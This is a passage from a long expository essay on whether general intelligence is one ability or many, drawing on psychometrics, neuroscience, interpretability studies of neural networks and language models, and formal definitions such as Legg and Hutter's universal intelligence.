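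Basketball can illustrate this with three capacities. Suppose that basketball depends on anticipating people and picturing space, babysitting on anticipating people and patience, and protein folding on picturing space and patience. If the three capacities are independent and each task depends equally on its two, every pair of tasks will correlate at 0.5. A single capacity that accounted for half the variation in each task would produce the same correlations. So even if good basketball players were unusually good at babysitting and protein folding, Gauthier couldn't conclude that one thing in the player's head does all three. But the example doesn't support Pinker either, because each capacity is used in two very different tasks, and the three tasks don't require three separate intelligences.

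Genetic data don't settle whether the tests share one general ability. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, a common factor accounted for 46.8 per cent of the genetic variance in 12 tests, with loadings from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning. This could mean that many genes affect one general ability, or that each gene affects a few elements and each test uses many of those elements, which would fit Thomson's idea.

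### Process overlap

A serious weakness of Thomson's model was that nobody could say what the elements were. Random sampling from one pool also can't explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial tests. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements. They added that repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, though the two tasks are very similar. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

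In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a version of Thomson's model called process overlap theory, which replaces his unspecified bonds with psychological processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as handling words or picturing shapes. Others are executive processes, which people use to direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Many tests require executive processes, but no single process is needed for every item of every test. Spatial tests correlate strongly with one another because they share spatial processes as well as executive ones, while a spatial test and a verbal test share mainly executive ones. The theory therefore produces the hierarchy that the original model lacked.

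It also has a rule for combining processes. A person has to pass the requirements of each domain separately, and the chance of getting an item right is the product of the chances of passing them:

chance of a correct answer = F(domain 1) × F(domain 2) × …, where F(s) = e^s / (1 + e^s)

The number *s* is the total amount by which the person's processes in that domain exceed the item's difficulty. A strong spatial process can therefore make up for another that is weak, but spatial strength can't make up for weak attention. Suppose someone is 3 units above what a puzzle requires spatially and 1 unit below what it requires of the executive processes. The chances of meeting these requirements are 95 and 27 per cent respectively, so the chance of solving the puzzle is about 26 per cent. If the surplus could cancel the shortfall, it would be 88 per cent.

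Weak executive processes are thus a bottleneck, which leads to predictions that Spearman's model doesn't make on its own. People with weak executive processes will fail many kinds of item for the same reason, while people with strong ones will fail mostly for domain-specific reasons. Tests should therefore correlate more strongly among less able people, whereas in the simple one-cause model each loading is the same at every level of ability. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* reports that the share of variation that *g* accounts for differs with age and ability. Conway and colleagues also use the theory to explain the "worst performance rule", the finding that people's slowest responses in a simple task predict their intelligence better than their fastest do. The slow responses presumably come from moments when attention slipped.

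Unlike the training studies, an experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* interfered with people's working memory while they solved matrix puzzles. When a second task occupied their central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, they did worse on difficult puzzles. Occupying the stores for sounds or images had no such effect. This suggests that people use executive processes to solve matrix puzzles, but researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many other kinds of task to show that the same processes are at work across domains.

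Researchers have struggled to say exactly what the executive processes are. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in tasks that required people to inhibit responses, shift between rules and remove items from working memory. One thing these tasks shared was general processing speed, which resembles the single cause that the theory was supposed to replace. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three datasets, the results didn't match their own simulation of the theory. They mainly blame the methods of the earlier studies, and admit that they had deliberately left the executive processes unspecified. Naming the bonds "executive" is progress, but the theory still needs to identify and measure them.

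### Abilities that help each other grow

Tests could also correlate without sharing any elements. In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out independent but help one another to develop. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about a problem, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another's presence:

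growth of x_i = a_i × x_i × (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i × Σ_j (M_ij × x_i × x_j / K_i)

The level of ability *i* is x_i, and a_i is its growth rate. K_i is the limit that the ability would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment. M_ij measures how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j (M_ij × x_j)

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

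Abilities can become correlated even if they help each other grow only very weakly. Suppose there are ten abilities, their limits are independent and vary equally, and every M_ij is 0.07, so that each point of one ability directly adds only 0.07 points to each of the others. Because the help passes back and forth, the adult abilities correlate at about 0.42. Van der Maas and colleagues proved that when all the effects are equal, mutualism produces exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so researchers can't distinguish the two models with a single round of testing.

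Studying how abilities develop might distinguish mutualism from a single common cause. If abilities become linked by helping one another, they should correlate less in young children than in adults, and early scores should be poor predictors of later ones. Improvement in one ability should also lead to faster growth in others. A single cause that is present from the start implies none of these things. Gilles Gignac has argued that *g* is already stable from the age of three, which would count against mutualism. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that the main premise of his criticism is wrong. The mutualism equation also makes the questionable assumption that the effects of abilities on one another are the same in everybody.

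The help can also come through other people. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a model by William Dickens in which a child who is slightly better at basketball gets better coaching, improves further and attracts still more support. The same can happen across domains, for instance if a coach at a good school also insists on homework. Skills in basketball and algebra would then improve together without sharing any process.

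Training experiments provide a rough check on these theories. In Sala and colleagues' figures, working-memory training produced a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on other memory tasks and probably no more than 0.07 on more distant tests. If the training raised the limit of one ability in the ten-ability example, each of the others would gain about 16 per cent as much once the abilities levelled off, or 0.04 standard deviations, which fits the data. In Thomson's model, if training strengthened every element of a test equally, another test that correlated with it at 0.4 would gain 40 per cent as much, or about 0.10, which is above the probable maximum of 0.07.

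That counts against the idea that practice strengthens shared elements, but the elements may still exist, since people can use a capacity without improving it. The result for mutualism matters mostly because it answers an obvious objection by showing that abilities that hardly affect one another in a training study could still be closely correlated after years of development.

The theories can also be true at the same time. Van der Maas and colleagues combine them in a single network in which abilities strengthen one another, tests draw on several abilities at once, and some abilities, such as working memory, have more influence than others. Working memory might then correlate almost perfectly with *g* without being its only cause.

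### Pinker's cars and pentathletes

In July 2022, Sarah Constantin asked Pinker why *g* should lose its meaning beyond the human range, and these rival explanations matter to her question. According to Aaronson, she pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g* as a statistical finding, and that *g* correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness.

Pinker replied that *g* resembles a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car, or a total score in the pentathlon. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, and better swimmers may on average be better fencers and shooters, but these correlations don't explain how engines or bodies work and can't be used to design a "supervehicle" or a "superathlete". He added that if superintelligence just meant enormous IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could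 already recall digits far better than any human but were no help in curing cancer.

SF, the student who turned digits into running times, is a human example of this. Digit span is a reasonable sign of *g* among people who haven't practised it, but it stopped being one for him once he had raised his score this way. A program written to recall digits is a more extreme case.

Pinker also said that *g* is one-dimensional only in the sense that a statistician can always extract a single component from correlated scores. This understates the finding, because although such a component always exists, the scores didn't have to correlate positively. If better swimmers in the pentathlon were usually worse shooters, for example, their total scores would be a poor guide to either skill.

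His own guess about the cause also fits Constantin's view better than his analogies do. He thinks *g* is probably "a global measure of neural fitness", reflecting factors such as the speed of nerve signals and the amount of brain tissue. If so, someone with the same kind of brain but faster nerves than any existing human should do better on most tests, and it would make sense to say that this person had more *g* than anyone before. If Thomson was right, a person could also have a record total, but only by being strong in a record number of separate elements. Either way, extrapolation makes sense for minds that resemble human ones. But it doesn't show an engineer how to build a machine, and Pinker's answer holds up on that point.

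### Strength and the football quotient

A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander defended intelligence as an ordinary, fuzzy concept, like strength, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. We can say this without believing in a pure essence of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at different things. Likewise, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but it may be pointless to ask whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

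Alexander thinks such words are useful as long as the abilities they cover correlate well enough. He notes that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as highly as the grip strength of people's left and right hands, at 0.76. However, squeezing is the same task with either hand, and the two halves of the SAT also have a lot in common, since both are written exams on material that schools teach.

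Alexander also mentions Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it makes sense to be surprised both that the best chess player alive had only a fairly high IQ and that someone who stood out purely for chess was in the top 1 per cent. The two reactions are compatible. Kasparov's IQ score was about 2.3 standard deviations above the general average. If he was the best of ten million players, he was about 5.2 standard deviations above their average at chess, so his IQ score is roughly what one would expect if chess skill and IQ correlated at 0.45, although one person is weak evidence for that correlation.

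A reply, *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, describes a "football quotient" that adds up dribbling, shooting and other soccer skills. It would be a decent measure of overall ability, and might even work for basketball players, but a tall player who heads the ball well and a fast one who is hopeless in defence could get the same score. Alexander could agree with this. A harder case is a test with a written part on the rules and a physical part on the pitch. Among American adults, the two scores would probably correlate, since people who play the game tend to learn its rules. GPT-4, the language model Alexander used as an example, might score in the top 1 per cent on the written part but couldn't take the physical one. A trained monkey might pass only the physical part.

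In the basketball example, people know the rules because they play, so the correlation depends on how people acquire their skills. It could be weak or absent in a group whose members acquire them differently, so a common factor among humans doesn't guarantee one among AI models. According to the reply, *g* may exist partly because human minds are all built in much the same way.

A commenter under the reply objected that each person's brain uses the same design of neuron throughout, but the design varies between people. Better neurons would then improve every part of the brain, even if vision and arithmetic used completely separate circuits, much as better steel would improve both the engine and the brakes of a car. So even if *g* had a single cause, as Spearman believed, that wouldn't show that people think about basketball and babysitting in the same way.

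### One person on a hundred days

*g* describes differences between people well. It ranks them in much the same order whichever varied set of tests they take, and Conway and colleagues note that it predicts school results, job performance and even health. But this doesn't explain how anyone solves a problem. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that knowing how much chess players have trained may explain why some are better than others, but explains almost nothing about how any of them plays. *Binet's Error* criticizes most researchers for turning to counting abilities and neglecting the older question of what makes one test item harder than another.

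Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether the correlations found between people also appear within each person. They asked 101 adults in Berlin, aged 20 to 31, to do the same nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks tested speed, memory for events and working memory, using words, numbers and shapes. The researchers could then calculate whether people who did well at one task also did well at the others, and whether each person's good days for one task were also good days for the others.

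The two sets of correlations were very different. Working memory contributed most to what the tasks had in common in both sets, but *g* was much weaker within people than between them. The pattern within people also varied, so no single structure described everybody. Someone who is better than average at both word lists and spatial puzzles may still do her best on them on different days.

The nine tasks could still share processes. Genes and years of schooling differ between people but hardly change in one adult over six months, so they can create correlations across people but not across days. The same is true of any shared capacity that stays constant from day to day, as eyesight does.

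## Are the same processes reused across tasks in brains and neural networks?

Researchers can look for shared processing directly by recording activity in a brain or an artificial network, or by disabling parts of it. Anything they find that several tasks share could be knowledge or a procedure, as in the example of the two shots. It could also be just a channel that carries information for many tasks without adding to it. For example, an arena's loudspeakers can announce a foul or a lost child, but the two announcements may have nothing else in common.

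### An argument for special-purpose minds

Before most of these experiments took place, philosophers and psychologists were debating whether a general-purpose mind could work at all. In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules, mental systems that each handle one kind of input. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, list his criteria, which include speed, automatic operation and reliable development without explicit learning. A particularly important criterion is that a person's other thoughts don't affect the module. For example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

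Fodor thought that perception and language were largely modular but reasoning was not, because almost any fact can matter when people decide what to believe. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went further, arguing in the 1990s that natural selection would have produced a separate mechanism for each recurring problem, such as choosing food, finding a mate or detecting cheats. Part of their argument, which resembles Pinker's, is that success means something different for each problem, so a general mechanism would have no single standard to learn from.

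A general mechanism would also have too many options. An animal that can do any of ten things at each moment has a million possible sequences of six actions, and it may have to choose one before a predator arrives. Some important events are too rare to learn about by trial and error. A special-purpose mechanism avoids these difficulties because natural selection has already narrowed what the animal notices and does.

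Fodor replied that a mind with modules still needs something more general. A mechanism for detecting cheats can operate only after something recognises that a situation involves an exchange, and whatever does this must be able to examine many kinds of situations. The philosopher Richard Samuels argued that specialised knowledge could explain what Cosmides and Tooby attributed to specialised mechanisms. One general reasoning mechanism could use separate bodies of knowledge about food, mates and cheats.

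In his reply, Samuels doesn't explain how the reader finds the right book in time. Burkart and colleagues suggest some ways. Inborn preferences can direct a hungry animal's attention to small red objects, and young animals can follow their mothers' gaze. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. These biases guide general learning without replacing it. Cosmides and Tooby therefore give good reason to doubt that a mind could consist only of general mechanisms, but little reason to doubt that it could have any.

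### Did general intelligence evolve?

Burkart and colleagues think that the earliest vertebrate minds may have been collections of inflexible adaptations. Clever-looking behaviour is compatible with this view because it can come from a fixed routine, as it does when the basketball player gets every choice right by following a card. A digging wasp, for example, measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside, but if something interrupts it partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again.

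They reviewed studies of rodents and primates and found them consistent with general intelligence, but they wanted more tests of whether a common factor in animals' scores reflects reasoning and flexibility. They prefer an explanation of its evolution that stresses social learning. A general ability to learn is risky for an animal on its own because it may learn useless things, but the ability is more useful to an animal that can copy successful adults.

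They also distinguish two origins for processes that look modular. Primary modules are evolved adaptations, while secondary modules are skills that an individual learns through general abilities and practises until they become automatic. For example, people can learn to solve algebraic equations quickly and effortlessly, although humans didn't evolve to do algebra. A specialised process in an adult brain could therefore come from general learning ability.

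Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, object that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" for several different things: adjusting to different environments, lacking modules, learning, reasoning, and having something like beliefs. Each may need its own evolutionary explanation. Even bryozoans, which are simple aquatic animals, can adjust to their surroundings. Octopuses solve problems but often meet one another only to mate, which is hard to reconcile with a theory based on social learning. The paper also cites research on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which behavioural flexibility was independent of innovativeness, problem-solving ability and brain size.

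Their objection is strong because traits that vary independently may not share a single evolutionary history. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object instead that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait. But Burkart and colleagues explicitly separate the statistical factor from the broader ability and ask for evidence that connects them. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, denies that theories of the mind have to be either modular or general. Burkart and colleagues take a similar view, since they describe human and animal minds as mixtures of the two.

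### Regions that respond to many hard tasks

The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to a set of brain regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes how Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested the idea by scanning people during easy and hard versions of several tasks, including arithmetic and memory for words and locations. They subtracted brain activity during the easy version from activity during the hard one to remove what both versions share, such as activity from looking at a screen. They also analysed each brain separately, because regions lie in slightly different places in different people, and averaging can make two neighbouring specialised regions look like one general region.

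In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) used scans of 449 people to locate the network more precisely. Ten areas in each hemisphere formed a core that was active in all three task comparisons. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports scans of 60 adults taking 12 parts of an intelligence test. The active regions for each pair of parts overlapped by 0.8 on average and never by less than 0.7, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. However, the parts alternated with rest rather than with easier versions, so some of that overlap may come from seeing the questions and giving answers.

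How specialised brain regions appear can depend on which conditions are compared. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, people did visual and auditory memory tasks. Subtracting brain activity during easy versions from activity during hard ones gave essentially identical patterns for the two senses. But comparing the easy versions with a baseline showed that most multiple-demand regions responded more strongly to visual material, and that regions biased towards one sense or the other lay right beside them.

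Two tasks can also activate the same region but be represented differently there. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns of activity within frontoparietal regions differed depending on whether a rule applied to something people saw or something they heard. These regions might therefore provide a shared channel, or a shared procedure such as directing attention, without holding all information in one common form.

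The tasks in these experiments differ a lot in content, but all are short laboratory tests. Nobody has scanned a person playing basketball and then looking after a toddler. If the player in Gauthier's comment uses the multiple-demand network for both, it is probably most active when something unexpected happens. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes the network as minimally engaged in habitual tasks and more engaged when people solve new problems or have to change a habitual response. The network might therefore be involved in adapting to a sudden change of rules but hardly involved in a practised free throw.

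### Brain damage and language

A brain region can be active during a task without contributing to it, so studies of brain damage are an important check. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much damage each of 80 patients had in the multiple-demand network and in the brain's language regions. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Of the two, only damage to the language regions predicted difficulty in producing words quickly, and it didn't predict the loss of fluid intelligence.

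This is stronger evidence than a scan, although the researchers didn't decide where the damage occurred. General ill health can't easily explain why damage in different places went with different losses. But a fluid intelligence test is only one kind of test, so the result doesn't show that the network is necessary in many domains. It also doesn't show what the network contributes, which could be executive processes, such as those in process overlap theory, or a channel that other processes need.

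Language seems to use brain regions that are largely separate from those used for other kinds of thinking. In 2011, Fedorenko and colleagues located people's language regions by comparing brain activity when they read sentences and when they read meaningless strings. These regions responded little or not at all when the same people did tasks involving arithmetic, working memory and music. Some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic.

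The language regions specialise in a kind of processing rather than a topic, since people use them to discuss basketball, babysitting and proteins. Their specialisation seems at first to support Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of gadgets, but it doesn't support the further claim that every goal and environment needs its own intelligence.

### One colour code with two responses

*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) looked for reuse in the activity of individual neurons. Two monkeys saw pictures that varied in colour, from red to green, and in shape, from a "bunny" to a "tee". They answered by looking at one of four corners, and the correct corner depended on the task.

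| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| First colour task | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| Second colour task | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

The same red picture requires different eye movements in the two colour tasks, much as the same shot can be right under one set of basketball rules and wrong under another. The first colour task also combines the colour judgement of the second with the eye movements of the non-colour task.

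The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and 601 in four other regions. They trained a program to tell whether the picture was red or green from prefrontal activity in one colour task. The program also worked on activity from the other colour task, although the monkeys were making different eye movements. A program trained to identify the response direction in the shape task also worked in the first colour task. Information about colour appeared about 63 milliseconds before information about the response, and on individual trials the strength of the colour information predicted that of the response information.

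So the brain appears to reuse both a representation of colour, which is a simple kind of knowledge, and a representation of where to look. But reuse of the colour representation varied between regions. Programs trained on one colour task transferred less well in three of the other regions and not at all in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, even though the striatum contained information about colour. The representation of where to look was shared in all five regions.

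These tasks are as similar as NBA and college basketball. Tafazoli and colleagues also recorded activity without altering it, so a shared pattern might be present without the monkeys using it. Two findings make that less likely. As the monkeys worked out that the first colour task was in force, the program's accuracy in reading colour rose from 64 to 69 per cent. Using separate recordings, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that animals performed better on a memory task with tones when the patterns in one prefrontal region overlapped more. The shared pattern was absent when the animals only had to listen.

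People can reuse such components in new tasks. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which people can respond correctly to new combinations of familiar rules on the first attempt. A program trained to recognise the rules from prefrontal activity during practised combinations can also recognise them during new ones. This is evidence that people are not limited to a fixed list of tasks, but it covers only new tasks that they can assemble from parts they already know.

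### Reusable parts in small networks

Researchers can switch off parts of an artificial network. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 simple tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. A recurrent network's activity feeds back into it, so it can keep information over time. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and respond in that direction after a delay. In another, it received the same input but had to respond in the opposite direction.

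The network held a direction in memory by settling into one of a ring of stable patterns of activity, as a ball stays wherever it is placed in a circular groove. It used the same ring for both tasks. It handled the tasks differently earlier, while receiving the direction, so the ring stored where to respond and not simply the direction received. Driscoll and colleagues call reusable parts like the ring "dynamical motifs". Because a motif carries out an operation, such as storing a direction or deciding between two categories, the tasks share a procedure.

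To test whether the networks needed these parts, the researchers silenced clusters of units. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another impaired tasks that required a response in the opposite direction but left the ordinary versions almost unchanged. This is direct evidence of reuse, but the reuse was limited. Some pairs of tasks had no motif in common, and three of the 15 tasks had a stage unlike anything in the others. The sharing also occurred in networks almost ten times as large, so a shortage of units doesn't explain it.

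Driscoll and colleagues then tested whether the parts help with learning a new task. They trained networks on two tasks that together contained the parts needed for a third, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. They then taught the networks the third task by changing only the connections from the signal that identifies it. These networks learned about as quickly and as well as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never practised responding in the opposite direction learned much more slowly or failed. The result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, and Driscoll and colleagues had specified the elements before testing for transfer.

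Networks trained on economic choices show a similar mixture. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks that had each learned five tasks. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks. The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and the networks used almost entirely separate patterns for it.

Driscoll and colleagues suspect that their networks developed reusable parts because the tasks consist of shared subtasks. If so, the results show that training can lead a network to reuse parts when tasks have subtasks in common, but not whether basketball and child care have useful subtasks in common.

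### Shared representations in language models

Language models handle a much wider range of subjects. In 2023, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found reuse across two tasks in a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. One task was to complete a sentence about two people with the correct name, and the other was to pick the colour of an object from a description of several objects. The model used many of the same attention heads for both, with an overlap of about 78 per cent. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Adjusting four heads to work in the colour task as they did in the name task raised accuracy from about 50 to 94 per cent. The subjects differ, but both tasks require the model to find the right word in the text and copy it, so again the shared element is a procedure.

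Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes exchange information through a common workspace. To look for something similar in Claude, they estimated how activity inside the model affects its tendency to say each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern for each word, which they could detect, remove or replace.

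They asked the model, for example, to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In a broader test, the researchers replaced the model's representation of one concept with another across several different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as it should if many processes use the same representation. The full test covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question about each. The replacement produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle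 small numbers in another way, or the method may fail to pick up the patterns it uses for them.

The researchers changed the representation and observed the effect, which is better evidence of reuse than similar activity alone. But only the representation is shared, and many processes can read it. One process might find the capital of a country and a completely separate one its language. The finding is therefore compatible with Pinker's gadgets, provided that they can exchange information. Processes with a common channel can still do more than the box of ten thousand separate programs, because they can use one another's results in new combinations.

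Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on this channel. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the channel, it named Victor Hugo. But with the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle. The model evidently represented the language in more than one form and used only one of them to answer the question about authors.

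Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, which is useful but falls far short of repeating the 192 trials.

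Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word patterns at each position in the text, across a range of the model's layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, so Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too sweeping. With the patterns removed, the model did much better on mathematical problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could read the intermediate results from the text instead of holding them internally.

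## Can any intelligence be general across all tasks?

A component of a brain or network can serve many tasks, but researchers can only show this for the tasks they test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula. This gave a normative model of general intelligence, meaning a precise account of what an ideally intelligent system would do. In the 2022 essay that Aaronson hosted, Pinker, who doubted general intelligence as such, still wrote that no logician had ever outlined such a model.

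### A score over every computable environment

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well things are going. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it includes the goal as well as the rules. Basketball played to win and basketball played to lose therefore count as two environments, as do NBA and college basketball. An agent's score is

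Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after any such history |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
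| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The instruction to add up the results |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. The weights are meant to reward agents that expect the simpler pattern.

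Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others scores about 0.03, while an agent that gets half the reward in all three scores about 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess. They rank it below a simple program that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation. They also note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

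The formula accommodates most of what Pinker wrote. It has a separate term, V, for each pairing of goal and environment, so there are as many standards of success as he claimed. Υ is the weighted total of these terms. However, we can't tell from the total how an agent achieved it, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care what an agent looks like on the inside. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment that fits its history and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a table of its first actions can score almost as high if the table is long enough and later rewards count for less. Such a table is a vastly larger version of the basketball player's card. So Pinker was wrong that nobody had proposed a normative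 model, but this one doesn't describe the mechanism he wanted.

### The choice of a reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. One approach is to generate random programs, use each as an environment, and average the agent's results. This gives only an estimate, but a definition isn't bad just because nobody can calculate it exactly. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

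A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on its language, or more precisely on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, equal to the length of a translator between the two. That hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a very long text. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so a 20-bit translator can change it by a factor of up to about a million.

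Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. A suitably chosen reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so any agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001. Another machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from a chosen routine, and then never gives reward again. An agent that follows the routine will score close to the maximum, and the routine can be anything a computer can carry out, including doing nothing.

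These machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. However, nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are simple. We could require a machine to have a short description on some other machine, but we would then have to choose that other machine. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution.

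*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Computing a score still requires some weighting, so even a definition that covers every computable environment depends on a decision about which ones matter most.

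### No free lunch with three spots on the court

Some people think a mathematical result in computer science, the no-free-lunch theorem, rules out general learning ability. To illustrate the theorem, suppose a coach has a fixed rule that tells players whether to shoot or pass from the corner, the wing and the top. With two options at each of three spots, there are eight possible rules. A new player learns what to do from the corner and the wing, and has to guess what to do from the top.

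| Corner | Wing | Top, under the two rules that fit | Player who copies the wing | Player who does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Shoot | Shoot or pass | Shoots, correct under one rule | Passes, correct under one rule |
| Shoot | Pass | Shoot or pass | Passes, correct under one rule | Shoots, correct under one rule |
| Pass | Shoot | Shoot or pass | Shoots, correct under one rule | Passes, correct under one rule |
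| Pass | Pass | Shoot or pass | Passes, correct under one rule | Shoots, correct under one rule |

If all eight rules are equally likely, both players are right half the time, and so is anyone using any other method, because the spots they have seen give no information about the one they haven't. David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that every learner gets an average of 50 per cent of unseen cases right across all possible yes/no problems.

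The theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely, so it doesn't apply if coaches prefer simple rules. Suppose "always shoot" and "always pass" each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six rules have one twelfth each. The player who copies the wing is then right two-thirds of the time, and the one who does the opposite is right only one-third of the time.

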